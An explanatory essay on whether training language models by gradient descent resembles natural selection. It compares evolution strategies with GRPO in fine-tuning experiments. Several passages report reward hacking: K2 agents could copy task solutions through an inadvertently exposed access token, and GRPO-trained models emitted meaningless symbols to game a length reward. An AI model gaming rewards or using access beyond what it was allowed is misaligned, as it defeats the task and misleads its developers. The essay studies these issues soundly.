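# Gradient descent and evolution: is training a language model like natural selection, and does it optimise a utility function?

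## What do gradient descent and evolutionary search each do?

Gradient descent and evolutionary search both improve something by repeated small changes. Gradient descent works out which direction of change lowers an error fastest and takes a short step that way. Developers use it to train almost all large language models. Evolutionary search, which is modelled on natural selection, makes varied copies of a candidate, scores them, and builds the next candidates from those that scored well. People who worry about what goals AI systems will end up with often compare training to natural selection. They argue that selection for reproduction produced humans, who invented contraception, so training a model for one thing may leave it pursuing another. The strength of this argument depends on what natural selection and gradient descent have in common.

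### A language model and its loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a list of probabilities for the next token, one for every token in the vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks a token from that list, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the sequence (the "attention" step) and then puts every position through a small neural network. A final step computes one score per vocabulary token and rescales them into probabilities that add up to one.

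Each layer's computation depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes six open models, the largest of which has 379 billion parameters. The list of those parameters, θ, is a point in a space of 379 billion dimensions, and training moves that point.

To know where to move it, developers need a number that measures how badly the model does. For text prediction they use the cross-entropy loss, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write in essentially this form:

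$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\ell} \log \pi_\theta(w_\ell \mid w_1, \dots, w_{\ell-1})$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the token that came next in a training text and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. If the model spread its probability evenly over all 250,624 tokens, each token in the text would add 12.4. Baptista and colleagues show that lowering this loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the training text and the model's output. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text exactly.

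Gradient descent lowers the loss with the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that show how much the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The learning rate η scales the step. In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a sample of the data, which makes the descent "stochastic". Most also use a refinement such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter based on earlier gradients.

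Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter using one forward pass and one backward pass. Nudging each parameter separately and measuring the change in loss would mean rerunning the model 379 billion times. The forward pass computes the loss and keeps the intermediate results. The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus to each operation in reverse order. For example, a one-parameter model might multiply its input of 3 by a weight of 2 and output 6 when the right answer is 5. If the loss is the squared error, its slope with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. The output has slope 3 with respect to the weight, so the loss has slope 2 × 3 = 6 with respect to the weight. A transformer needs much longer chains of products, but these share most of their factors, and the backward pass computes each shared factor only once.

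Because of that sharing, computing a full gradient takes only a few times as long as evaluating the function once, whether the function has a thousand parameters or a trillion. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple at less than six, and typically two to three. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a usual figure of four to five. The method does need more memory, because the computer has to hold the intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

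### The stages of training

Developers apply this kind of update in stages, changing the data and the objective as they go. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. In this stage the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest K2 model. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but uses demonstrations of the behaviour the developers want, such as dialogues in which an assistant answers well. The amount of fine-tuning data varies widely. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example of 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining, while the K2 Team used 330 billion, about 2 per cent of its pretraining figure.

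Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed text with the model's own outputs. The model produces an answer or a long series of actions in a software environment, a grader assigns a reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Baptista and colleagues point out that because the model generates its own training examples, the data change whenever the parameters do. The order of the later training stages varies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, while the K2 Team trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, merged their weights, and then fine-tuned the result on demonstrations.

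*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for the reinforcement stage. The model answers the same question several times. To weight each answer, the program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A gradient step then makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The original version also had a KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, but the K2 Team left it out.

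In GRPO, the gradient passes through the model's probabilities but not through the reward. The grader, which may be a unit test or another language model, returns only a number, not how that number would change if the answer were slightly different. So even the gradient-based training of current models includes a step of trying out answers and favouring those that score well.

### Evolutionary algorithms

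An evolutionary algorithm makes that step the whole of the method. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, give a scheme that the various kinds have in common:

1. Start with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones. Each has a genotype, the string of bits or numbers that encodes it.
2. Score every candidate with a fitness function.
3. Select parents, giving better candidates better odds. In tournament selection, for instance, the program draws a few at random and takes the best of those.
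4. Create offspring. Recombination, or crossover, builds a child out of parts of two parents, and mutation changes a copy at random. Whatever these operations leave alone, the child inherits unchanged.
5. Score the offspring, let some of them replace some of the parents, and go back to step 3.

The best score can fall from one round to the next if the replacement rule lets only offspring survive, but not if parents and offspring compete together for places. Eiben and Schoenauer describe the procedure as a balance between selection, which pushes towards quality but reduces the population's diversity, and mutation and recombination, which restore that diversity. Variation is blind, in that the fitness function does not determine the direction of a mutation. Only the scores guide the search, and computing them takes about 99 per cent of the work in most practical problems.

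Genetic algorithms, which John Holland developed in the United States in the 1960s, typically encode candidates as strings of bits and rely on crossover. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in Germany in the same decade, work on lists of real numbers and mutate them by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Early versions did not use crossover. A language model's weights are a list of real numbers, so evolution strategies are the natural choice for training one.

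In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trace evolution strategies from Rechenberg's 1965 procedure, which compared one parent with one child and kept the better, to modern versions that keep none of the children. The modern versions score a batch of noisy copies of the parent, then move the parent by a weighted sum of the noise added to each copy, with weights based on the scores. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving a language model only in the direction of the best of 30 copies. The model improved, but the weighted sum did much better.

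*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares this update with GRPO's. Both methods normalise their scores by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but GRPO compares several answers from one set of weights, whereas an evolution strategy compares several sets of weights.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary search to fine-tune all the parameters of models with billions of parameters, using 30 noisy copies per round and no backpropagation. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on networks of a few million parameters at most. For a long time, specialists did not expect evolutionary search to do well at this kind of task. Eiben and Schoenauer called it a mistake to compete with high-performing numerical methods on continuous problems, except where those methods fail or do not apply.

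Like a genetic algorithm, natural selection involves variation, inheritance and differential success, but nobody wrote its fitness function. Fitness in biology means expected reproductive success, which summarises how organisms of a given type fare in their environment. Nothing calculates this figure and then uses it to pick parents. The environment includes other evolving organisms, so what counts as fit can change as the population does. In a genetic algorithm, a programmer chooses the score in advance and can hold it fixed.

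### One step of each

An example with two parameters shows the difference between gradient descent and evolutionary search. Let the loss be $L(a,b) = a^2 + 3b^2$, a bowl with its lowest point at (0, 0), and suppose both methods start at (2, 1), where the loss is 7.

The slopes are 2a and 6b, so at the starting point the gradient is (4, 6). With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to (2 − 0.4, 1 − 0.6) = (1.6, 0.4), and the loss drops to 3.04. But the slopes describe the loss only near the starting point. With a learning rate of 0.5, the same gradient would make the step overshoot the minimum and land at (0, −2), where the loss is 12.

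Now an evolutionary round from the same start, with four mutants:

| Mutant | Random change | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.3, −0.4) | (2.3, 0.6) | 6.37 |
| B | (−0.5, −0.2) | (1.5, 0.8) | 4.17 |
| C | (−0.3, +0.3) | (1.7, 1.3) | 7.96 |
| D | (+0.2, +0.5) | (2.2, 1.5) | 11.59 |

The search keeps the best candidate, so it moves to B. This step takes four evaluations and lowers the loss, in a direction roughly 35 degrees away from steepest descent. Recombination can do better here. A child with B's first number and A's second sits at (1.5, 0.6) and has a loss of 3.33, lower than either parent's. This works because each parameter adds to this loss separately. Where parameters matter only in combination, splicing two good candidates can easily produce a bad one.

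Evolutionary search has an advantage where there is no useful slope. If the bowl were a staircase of flat steps, the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and gradient descent would not move, but a random mutation could still land on a lower step. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies for a related reason. Its score depends on how a model's answer to a question fits with the model's separate answer to a "meta" question about it, and standard training on one example at a time provides no gradient for that score.

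### What training improves and what a model aims at

The loss, the reward and the fitness score are all training objectives, meaning quantities that a training procedure improves. A goal of the trained model, by contrast, would be an outcome that the model's outputs tend to bring about across varied circumstances, including ones absent from training. Anyone with the training code can find the objective there, but finding out whether the model has a goal, and which one, takes experiments on the model.

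The K2 models show that the score optimised in training can differ from what the developers wanted. During reinforcement learning of the specialist for office work, the optimised score rose from 58.9 to 80.2 per cent, while the score for the task itself rose only from 69.3 to 80.3 per cent. The K2 Team attributes about half of the larger gain to avoiding penalties, for example for malformed commands to software tools. In another episode, the developers gave the agents' test environments an access token that inadvertently opened private repositories where the agents could find solutions to their tasks. A copied solution can earn the same reward as one the agent worked out, and the update strengthens whatever led to the reward. A model trained this way might aim to solve tasks, it might be reward-seeking and aim for a good score from whatever does the grading, or it might have no aim, only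 many habits that scored well. The objective cannot distinguish between these possibilities as long as they lead to the same score.

Disputes about whether training resembles evolution often run together four claims, and evidence for one can pass for evidence for another.

The path claim is that the two searches, started from the same weights, pass through nearly the same points. In the bowl they are already at different points after one step, although both would eventually get close to (0, 0). In a landscape with many valleys, different routes may end in different valleys.

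The equation claim is that one mathematical law describes how both processes change things over time, whether those things are genes in a population or behaviours in a model. This could be true even if the two processes follow different paths. It also wouldn't show that they are alike in other ways. For example, the same equation for exponential growth describes both bacteria and compound interest, which are otherwise very different.

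The product claim is that because natural selection left humans with drives that diverge from reproductive success, gradient descent will leave models with goals that diverge from their training objective. Support for this claim has to come from details that a shared equation doesn't specify: what varies, what gets scored, and how much information each step carries.

The utility claim, which concerns only the finished model, is that the model's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes). This requires its preferences to be consistent in certain ways. Successful optimisation does not establish that the claim is true. For example, the point (0, 0) minimises the bowl's loss perfectly, but a pair of numbers has no preferences. The utility claim could also be true even if the other claims were false, since a model could have consistent preferences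 over outcomes that were never part of its loss.

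## When does mutation with selection amount to following the gradient?

In the bowl example, the best of four mutants moved at about 35 degrees to the direction of steepest descent. Different random changes would have given a different angle. But if the mutations are small enough, these errors cancel over many repetitions, and the average move points straight down the gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved this for a very simple evolutionary procedure in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020; published in *Nature Communications* in 2021).

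### The proof for one mutating network

The procedure uses a single network with parameters x and a loss U(x). Each round has three steps:

1. The program adds an independent random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Call the whole list of changes ε.
2. It computes the resulting change in the loss, ΔU = U(x + ε) − U(x).
3. It keeps the mutated network with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)) and otherwise goes back to the old one.

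Every mutation that lowers the loss survives, and one that raises the loss is less likely to survive the larger the increase. The number β sets how strict the selection is. A mutation that raises the loss by 0.5 survives 61 per cent of the time if β is 1, but only 0.7 per cent if β is 10.

For a small mutation, the change in loss is close to ε·∇U, which is each parameter's change multiplied by its slope and added up. Half of all mutations then go uphill and half downhill. If the program accepted everything, the average move would be zero, because each mutation is exactly as likely as its mirror image. But it rejects a fraction of the uphill mutations, roughly βε·∇U. The average move is therefore minus the average of what it rejects:

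$$\langle \Delta x_i \rangle \approx -\beta \,\big\langle \epsilon_i\,(\epsilon\cdot\nabla U)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{uphill}} \big\rangle = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big\langle \epsilon_i\,(\epsilon\cdot\nabla U) \big\rangle = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor of one half appears because the product in the brackets has the same value for a mutation and its mirror image, so the uphill mutations contribute exactly half of the full average. In the full average, the terms that combine changes to different parameters cancel out because those changes are independent, which leaves σ² times the slope for parameter i.

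This is a gradient descent step with learning rate βσ²/2. Individual moves scatter around it with a variance of about σ² in each parameter, since nearly all very small mutations survive. Whitelam and colleagues write the result as an equation for change over time:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i} + \xi_i(t)$$

Here ξ is white noise, which is independent from one moment to the next. The proof does not depend on the design of the network or require a population, since one network that mutates and sometimes reverts is enough.

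If U = x², x = 1, σ = 0.1 and β = 1, the slope is 2, so the average move is −(0.01/2) × 2 = −0.01, while the noise is 0.1, ten times as large. (Without the small-mutation approximation, the average move is −0.0091.) We can therefore learn almost nothing about the slope from one step. But drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps the average run has moved from 1 to about 0.37, and individual runs have a standard deviation of about 0.66 around that point. The runs never settle. In the long run the network visits each point with a probability proportional to e^(−βU), here a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.71, whereas gradient descent from the same start would come to rest at zero.

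A stricter program might accept only mutations that do not raise the loss, which corresponds to β = ∞. The approximation above then fails, and Whitelam and colleagues derive a different average move:

$$\langle \Delta x_i \rangle \approx -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{1}{|\nabla U|}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

Dividing the gradient by its length makes the average step about 0.4σ long, however steep the slope is. The noise variance drops to σ²/2. In the example, the average move becomes −0.04, with noise of about 0.07. Whitelam and colleagues identify this with "clipped" gradient descent, in which the program limits the length of each step.

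They also checked the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 parameters and strict selection, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs followed gradient descent closely, though the largest weights differed somewhat. With 7,489 parameters in eight hidden layers, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. With β = 1,000 instead of strict selection, on a network with 256 hidden units, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still followed it.

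The averages agreed in the sine-wave tests, but they need not agree elsewhere. The average of the slopes that many runs encounter equals the slope at their average position only if the landscape is a simple bowl or the runs stay close together. If half the runs enter one valley and half another, the average of their parameters may lie on the ridge in between, giving a network that no run produced. The proof therefore supports the claim about the path only for the average of many runs from the same start, and only for a while. Whitelam and colleagues found that the agreement lasts longer when the mutations are smaller.

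### Many noisy copies at once

The procedure in the proof learns nothing from a rejected mutant except that it was worse. The evolution strategies that researchers now use on neural networks draw on every copy, good or bad. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. If copy i has parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of bell-curve noise, and earns the reward Rᵢ, then a round with N copies moves θ in the direction

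$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\epsilon_i$$

To see what this sum estimates, write F(θ) for the reward at θ, and consider the average reward of the whole cloud of possible copies:

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] = \int F(z)\,p_\sigma(z-\theta)\,dz$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the bell curve. Moving θ slides the bell curve along and leaves F where it is, so only the bell curve needs differentiating. Its derivative with respect to θ is the bell curve itself times (z − θ)/σ², and z − θ is σε. Therefore

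$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

The sum ĝ averages N samples of the quantity inside this expectation, so it is an unbiased estimate of ∇F_σ, meaning its expected value is exactly ∇F_σ. This holds for noise of any size, unlike the proof for a single mutating network, but ĝ estimates the gradient of the smoothed reward F_σ, not of F.

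Smoothing gives the method a slope where the original reward has none. Suppose F is 1 when a single parameter is above zero and 0 otherwise, like a grader that marks answers right or wrong. At θ = −0.1 the reward is flat, so gradient descent would not move. With σ = 0.1, 16 per cent of the copies land above zero, and the smoothed reward has a slope of 2.4. This helps only if the noise is large enough to carry some copies over the threshold. At θ = −1 with the same σ, fewer than one copy in 10²³ would cross it, and an evolution strategy would not move either.

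Programs rarely use the raw rewards. If every copy scores between 99 and 101, the formula adds up noise lists with almost equal weights, and the 100 points they share add only randomness. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) compares the raw formula with one that uses each copy's gain over the unperturbed network. The two differ by a term that is zero on average and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so subtracting a baseline removes noise without changing the expected direction. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that the usual normalisation by mean and standard deviation is a key part of fine-tuning language models.

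### What smoothing selects for

An evolution strategy improves the average score of a cloud of networks, so the network at the centre may not be the best one. For example, two valleys with losses x² and 100x² both reach zero at the bottom, so ordinary gradient descent can't reach a lower loss in one than in the other. But for a cloud with standard deviation σ = 0.1 centred at the bottom, the average loss is 0.01 in the wide valley and 1 in the narrow one. For any smooth loss, averaging adds approximately σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all parameter directions, so it favours places where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly.

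Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that the two methods can end up in different places when the cloud of mutated copies is wide. One of their two-dimensional landscapes was a hill with a small hole of zero reward in place of its summit. With a wide cloud (σ = 0.16), the evolution strategy centred the cloud over the hole, because most of the copies then landed on the high ground around it. With a narrow cloud (σ = 0.002), it stopped at the edge of the hole, much as gradient following did. On another landscape, a rising path that gradually narrowed, gradient following reached the end but a wide cloud stopped early.

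A wide cloud also crossed a stretch of zero reward to reach higher reward on the far side. When Lehman and colleagues removed the higher reward, the cloud stayed where it was. Gradient following crossed the stretch only when they added momentum, which keeps the search moving in the direction it was already going. Momentum also carried it into the zero-reward stretch when there was no higher reward beyond.

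They then looked for the effect in larger networks, with about 167,000 weights each, that made a simulated humanoid walk. They trained ten networks with each of three methods: an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. All the networks scored about 6,000. When they added noise with σ = 0.02 to the weights, the networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others, and those from the genetic algorithm kept the least. The genetic algorithm had used mutations about nine times smaller than this noise, because larger ones destabilised it. The robustness came from averaging over a wide cloud, and evolutionary search without that averaging did not produce it.

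### The price of guessing the gradient

An unbiased estimate can still be a very poor one. Suppose the reward is linear near θ and free of noise, with gradient G. After subtracting the reward at the centre, copy i contributes εᵢ(εᵢ·G) to the estimate. These contributions average to G, but each also points in a largely random direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the expected squared error of an average over N directions in d dimensions:

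$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat g - G|^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\,|G|^2$$

When d is much larger than N, the estimate is the true gradient plus an error about √(d/N) times as long. The error is nearly at right angles to G, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient:

$$\cos \approx \frac{|G|}{\sqrt{|G|^2 + (d/N)\,|G|^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d}}$$

With 30 copies and 4 billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00009, and the angle is 89.995 degrees. A better weighting of the same copies would barely help, because only about 0.00009 of the gradient's length typically lies within the 30 dimensions that 30 random directions span. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take 1.3 billion directions per step. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with about as much compute as a few evaluations.

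An early experiment allows a check on this formula. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network with 3,274,634 parameters to recognise handwritten MNIST digits. At each step they computed both the evolutionary estimate and the gradient from backpropagation on the same 50 images. With 10,000 copies, the correlation between the two was 3.9 per cent and stayed steady throughout training. The formula gives 5.5 per cent for 10,000 independent directions and 3.9 per cent for 5,000. Salimans and colleagues ran copies in mirrored pairs, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted, so 10,000 copies tested 5,000 directions. Zhang and colleagues do not mention pairs, but counting one direction for every two copies also fits their other measurement. They needed about 274,000 copies for a correlation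 of 20 per cent, and the formula gives 20.0 per cent for 137,000 directions.

The network still learned well, reaching 96.99 per cent accuracy after 2,000 updates, against 98.69 per cent for gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues could predict its progress by adding independent noise to the true gradient until the correlation matched that of evolution strategies. The two learning curves were almost identical. Using this substitute, which required less computation, they estimated that at a 20 per cent correlation evolution strategies would nearly match gradient descent after 40,000 updates, with 98.99 per cent accuracy against 99.11. The backpropagated gradient was also only approximate, since the gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39 per cent.

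A low cosine does less harm than it seems to, because a step can be long in useless directions without spoiling anything. On a linear slope, an estimate with expected value G improves the reward by the same average amount as G itself. The damage comes from curvature. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and suppose the search takes a step of −η times the estimated gradient. The expected change in the loss is then approximately

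$$-\eta\,|G|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(G^{\top}HG + \frac{|G|^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H + G^{\top}HG}{N}\right)$$

The penalty from the random part of the step depends mainly on tr H / N, where tr H is the sum of the curvatures. It does not depend directly on the number of parameters. If the landscape curves in only a hundred directions out of 4 billion, the remaining directions add nothing to the penalty. Salimans and colleagues make a similar point with a linear model, where duplicating every input doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder.

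The number of directions that matter in a given model therefore has to be found by experiment. Qiu and colleagues improved billion-parameter models with 30 copies per round, and Ba and colleagues found that larger pretrained models needed fewer copies, so the parameter count alone is a bad guide to that number.

### Where the equivalence stops

The proof for a single mutating network requires mutations so small that the loss is almost linear across them. According to Whitelam and colleagues, the search still approximates gradient descent when mutations are somewhat larger. With larger mutations still, the network continues to learn but follows a different path from gradient descent, and with very large ones it makes no progress in any reasonable time. The required size depends on the network and the task, and researchers can find it by shrinking the mutations until the rescaled results stop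 changing.

Mutations also have to be equally likely in every direction for the average move to follow the ordinary gradient. If some parameters mutate more than others, each gets its own learning rate, but under the finite-β rule the average move still leads downhill when mutations are tiny. For larger mutations, Kaya and Hashemi prove that the average update is guaranteed to be the gradient of some quantity, for every reward function and noise size, only if the noise distribution is the same in every direction. They studied EGGROLL, a fast evolution strategy whose noise lacks this symmetry, and constructed a reward function on which its average update pushes the parameters away from a maximum. On quadratic rewards such as the bowl, however, EGGROLL's average update equals the true gradient whatever the size of the noise.

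On a perfectly flat region the gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't move. The procedure with finite β accepts every mutation and wanders at random, and the formula for β = ∞ is undefined because it divides by the gradient's length. The two methods therefore behave differently even when mutations are tiny, as they do on the staircase of flat steps.

Other parts of evolution do not fit the equation. Recombination can produce a child far from both parents, and the slope at either parent does not determine whether the child will work. A mutation that adds a connection or a layer changes the number of parameters, whereas a gradient is defined over a fixed set of them. Whitelam and colleagues exclude structural changes and populations whose members exchange information, and say these more complicated schemes do not correspond to simple gradient descent.

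An evolution strategy also does not maintain a diverse population, because it merges its thousands of copies into a single set of parameters at the end of each round. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the copies "pseudo-offspring" and point out that natural evolution does not combine hundreds or thousands of individuals into one. In nature, several types can persist side by side, and which does best may depend on how common each is. Describing this requires an equation for frequencies in a population, such as the Price equation, rather than one for the movement of a single point.

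### The dispute over small steps

Some defenders of the comparison between evolution and training have applied the small-mutation argument to biology. They replace the network with a lineage in which a parent has two slightly different offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. If the genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers, fitness is a fixed function of those numbers, and mutations are tiny and symmetric, the average step again follows the gradient. They extend the argument to larger populations by making one of two assumptions. The first is that each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next arises. The second is that all lineages eventually mix and mutations do not change one another's effect on fitness.

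Critics reply that the gradient was bound to appear, because any smooth landscape is close to a tilted plane over a small enough area, and the only special direction on a tilted plane is the slope. If mutations favour no direction themselves, any systematic movement must be along the gradient. By that standard, almost every optimiser that does not compute second derivatives would count as equivalent to gradient descent. Yet developers choose carefully between plain gradient descent and Adam, because the two differ in speed and in the networks they produce.

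The noise in stochastic gradient descent also differs from mutation, because it comes from the choice of training examples and can correlate the changes in different weights. If every example that pushes one weight up also pushes another up, the noise moves both together, whereas mutations shift them independently. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this objection. Their evolution strategy behaved like gradient descent with independent noise added to the noise from the batches, so mutation did not reproduce the batch noise. Critics also expect a population spread over a high-dimensional landscape to split into many separate lineages, whereas gradient descent follows a single path.

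Defenders answer that the two processes have more in common than being local and random searches, since both move uphill on average, and that very simple models have taught biologists a lot. They doubt that step sizes or the shape of the noise matter for the conclusions people want to draw, because variants of gradient descent differ from one another in the same ways. They concede more about changing environments, saying that real evolution is similar to gradient descent only locally and that over longer periods it is more like self-play, in which a system trains against opponents that improve along with it.

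The critics' symmetry argument is sound, but the result still explains how blind variation can make progress among millions of parameters, and it quantifies the computation this takes. It is much less useful for predicting a trained model's goals, because the proof holds for any network and any smooth loss, whatever goals, if any, the trained model ends up with.

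## What happens when a language model is trained by evolution instead of gradients?

Since 2025, several groups have fine-tuned the same pretrained models with GRPO and with an evolution strategy (ES), using the same rewards. Both methods can teach a model a new task about equally well. But ES moves the weights much further than GRPO does, in an almost unrelated direction, and in some experiments it has damaged skills the reward did not cover.

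### Learning arithmetic puzzles from 30 noisy copies

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. In each of 500 rounds, their program made 30 copies of the model, added noise with σ = 0.001 to every parameter and scored the copies on puzzles from a training set of 200. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so the scores differed only because the weights did. Instead of storing 30 models, the program kept the random seed for each copy and regenerated the noise from it, one layer at a time.

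They compared ES with GRPO and with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older gradient-based method that trains a second network to predict rewards. They gave every method the same number of scored answers. Qwen-2.5-3B solved 10.0 per cent of new puzzles before training, 20.1 per cent after PPO, 32.5 per cent after GRPO with 30 answers per question, and 60.5 per cent after ES.

Qiu and colleagues presented the revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They report the same figure for ES but compare it with stronger baselines, including a second implementation of GRPO and a variant called Dr.GRPO, which does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of Countdown puzzles solved.

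| Model | Before training | First GRPO version, 30 answers | Best gradient-based result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 52.8 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

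ES still scores highest in every row, but on the smallest model its lead over GRPO shrinks from 13.9 points to 0.9. Much of the original gap on that model came from how GRPO was implemented rather than from a general weakness of gradients.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES implementation and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by less than five points. The gap was much larger only on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO reached 37.6 per cent and ES 15.2. The ES figure is close to the 16.8 per cent in the table, but the GRPO figure is more than twice any gradient-based result there. So on this model the two groups' results differ mainly in how well GRPO worked.

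A third comparison, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, slightly favours ES. Qwen3-4B was trained on 200 examples of each of four tasks. After 300 rounds, ES scored higher than GRPO on Countdown (78.6 against 74.5 per cent), mathematics (74.0 against 68.8), chemistry (76.5 against 74.9) and yes-or-no reading questions (88.1 against 86.6). After 100 rounds, ES was behind on chemistry but ahead on the other three. Together, the three studies don't show that either method is generally better at learning tasks of this kind.

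ES also works on harder puzzles. Qiu and colleagues used it to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.2 to 29.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern-finding, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 2.5 to 69.5 per cent on Sudoku. They did not report GRPO results for either task.

### Does ES exploit the reward less?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not want. Their evidence comes from training Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward depended only on how much the answer's length differed from that of the shortest correct answer, so any single character would earn the maximum reward for the question "3+5=".

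Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when the KL penalty was weak or absent. Models trained with ES produced no such strings, even without a KL penalty. The best ES setting reached an average reward of 0.919 with a KL divergence of 0.81 from the original model, compared with 0.911 and 1.59 for the best GRPO setting without reward hacking.

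They suggest two reasons for this. GRPO explores by picking tokens at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to find one that exploits the reward. ES explores by changing the weights instead, and a hack that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little to the average score of the copies.

The second reason doesn't apply to hacks that survive small changes to the weights. If a coding agent has learned to copy solutions from a repository it shouldn't have access to, most slightly altered versions of that agent can probably still copy them, so the cloud's average score would rise. The experiment is also very small, with two training and eight test questions. It shows that one crude hack appeared under GRPO and not under ES, which is weak evidence about whether ES would prevent reward-seeking in a capable model.

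### Similar scores from very different weights

In the Qwen3-4B runs, ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but ES changed the weights far more. The researchers measured the distance between the weights before and after training, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. After training on Countdown, this distance was 87.28 for ES and 1.00 for GRPO. After further training on the other three tasks in turn, it was 173.00 for ES and 1.84 for GRPO.

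ES also spreads its changes more widely. After training on Countdown, 88 per cent of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 3.8 per cent under ES. By a measure called stable rank, the changes to a typical weight matrix were concentrated in roughly 60 independent directions under GRPO, compared with 1,100 under ES.

The overall changes made by ES and GRPO are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001. If ES had found GRPO's change and added unrelated noise 87 times as long, we would expect a cosine of about 1/87, or 0.011, which is around a hundred times larger. Either most of GRPO's movement was also irrelevant to the task, or the two methods improved the model through different changes.

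Ba and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They looked at the 100 largest changes in Llama-3.2-3B after training on school mathematics problems. Under ES, 72 were in normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals passing between layers. Under GRPO, all 100 were in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

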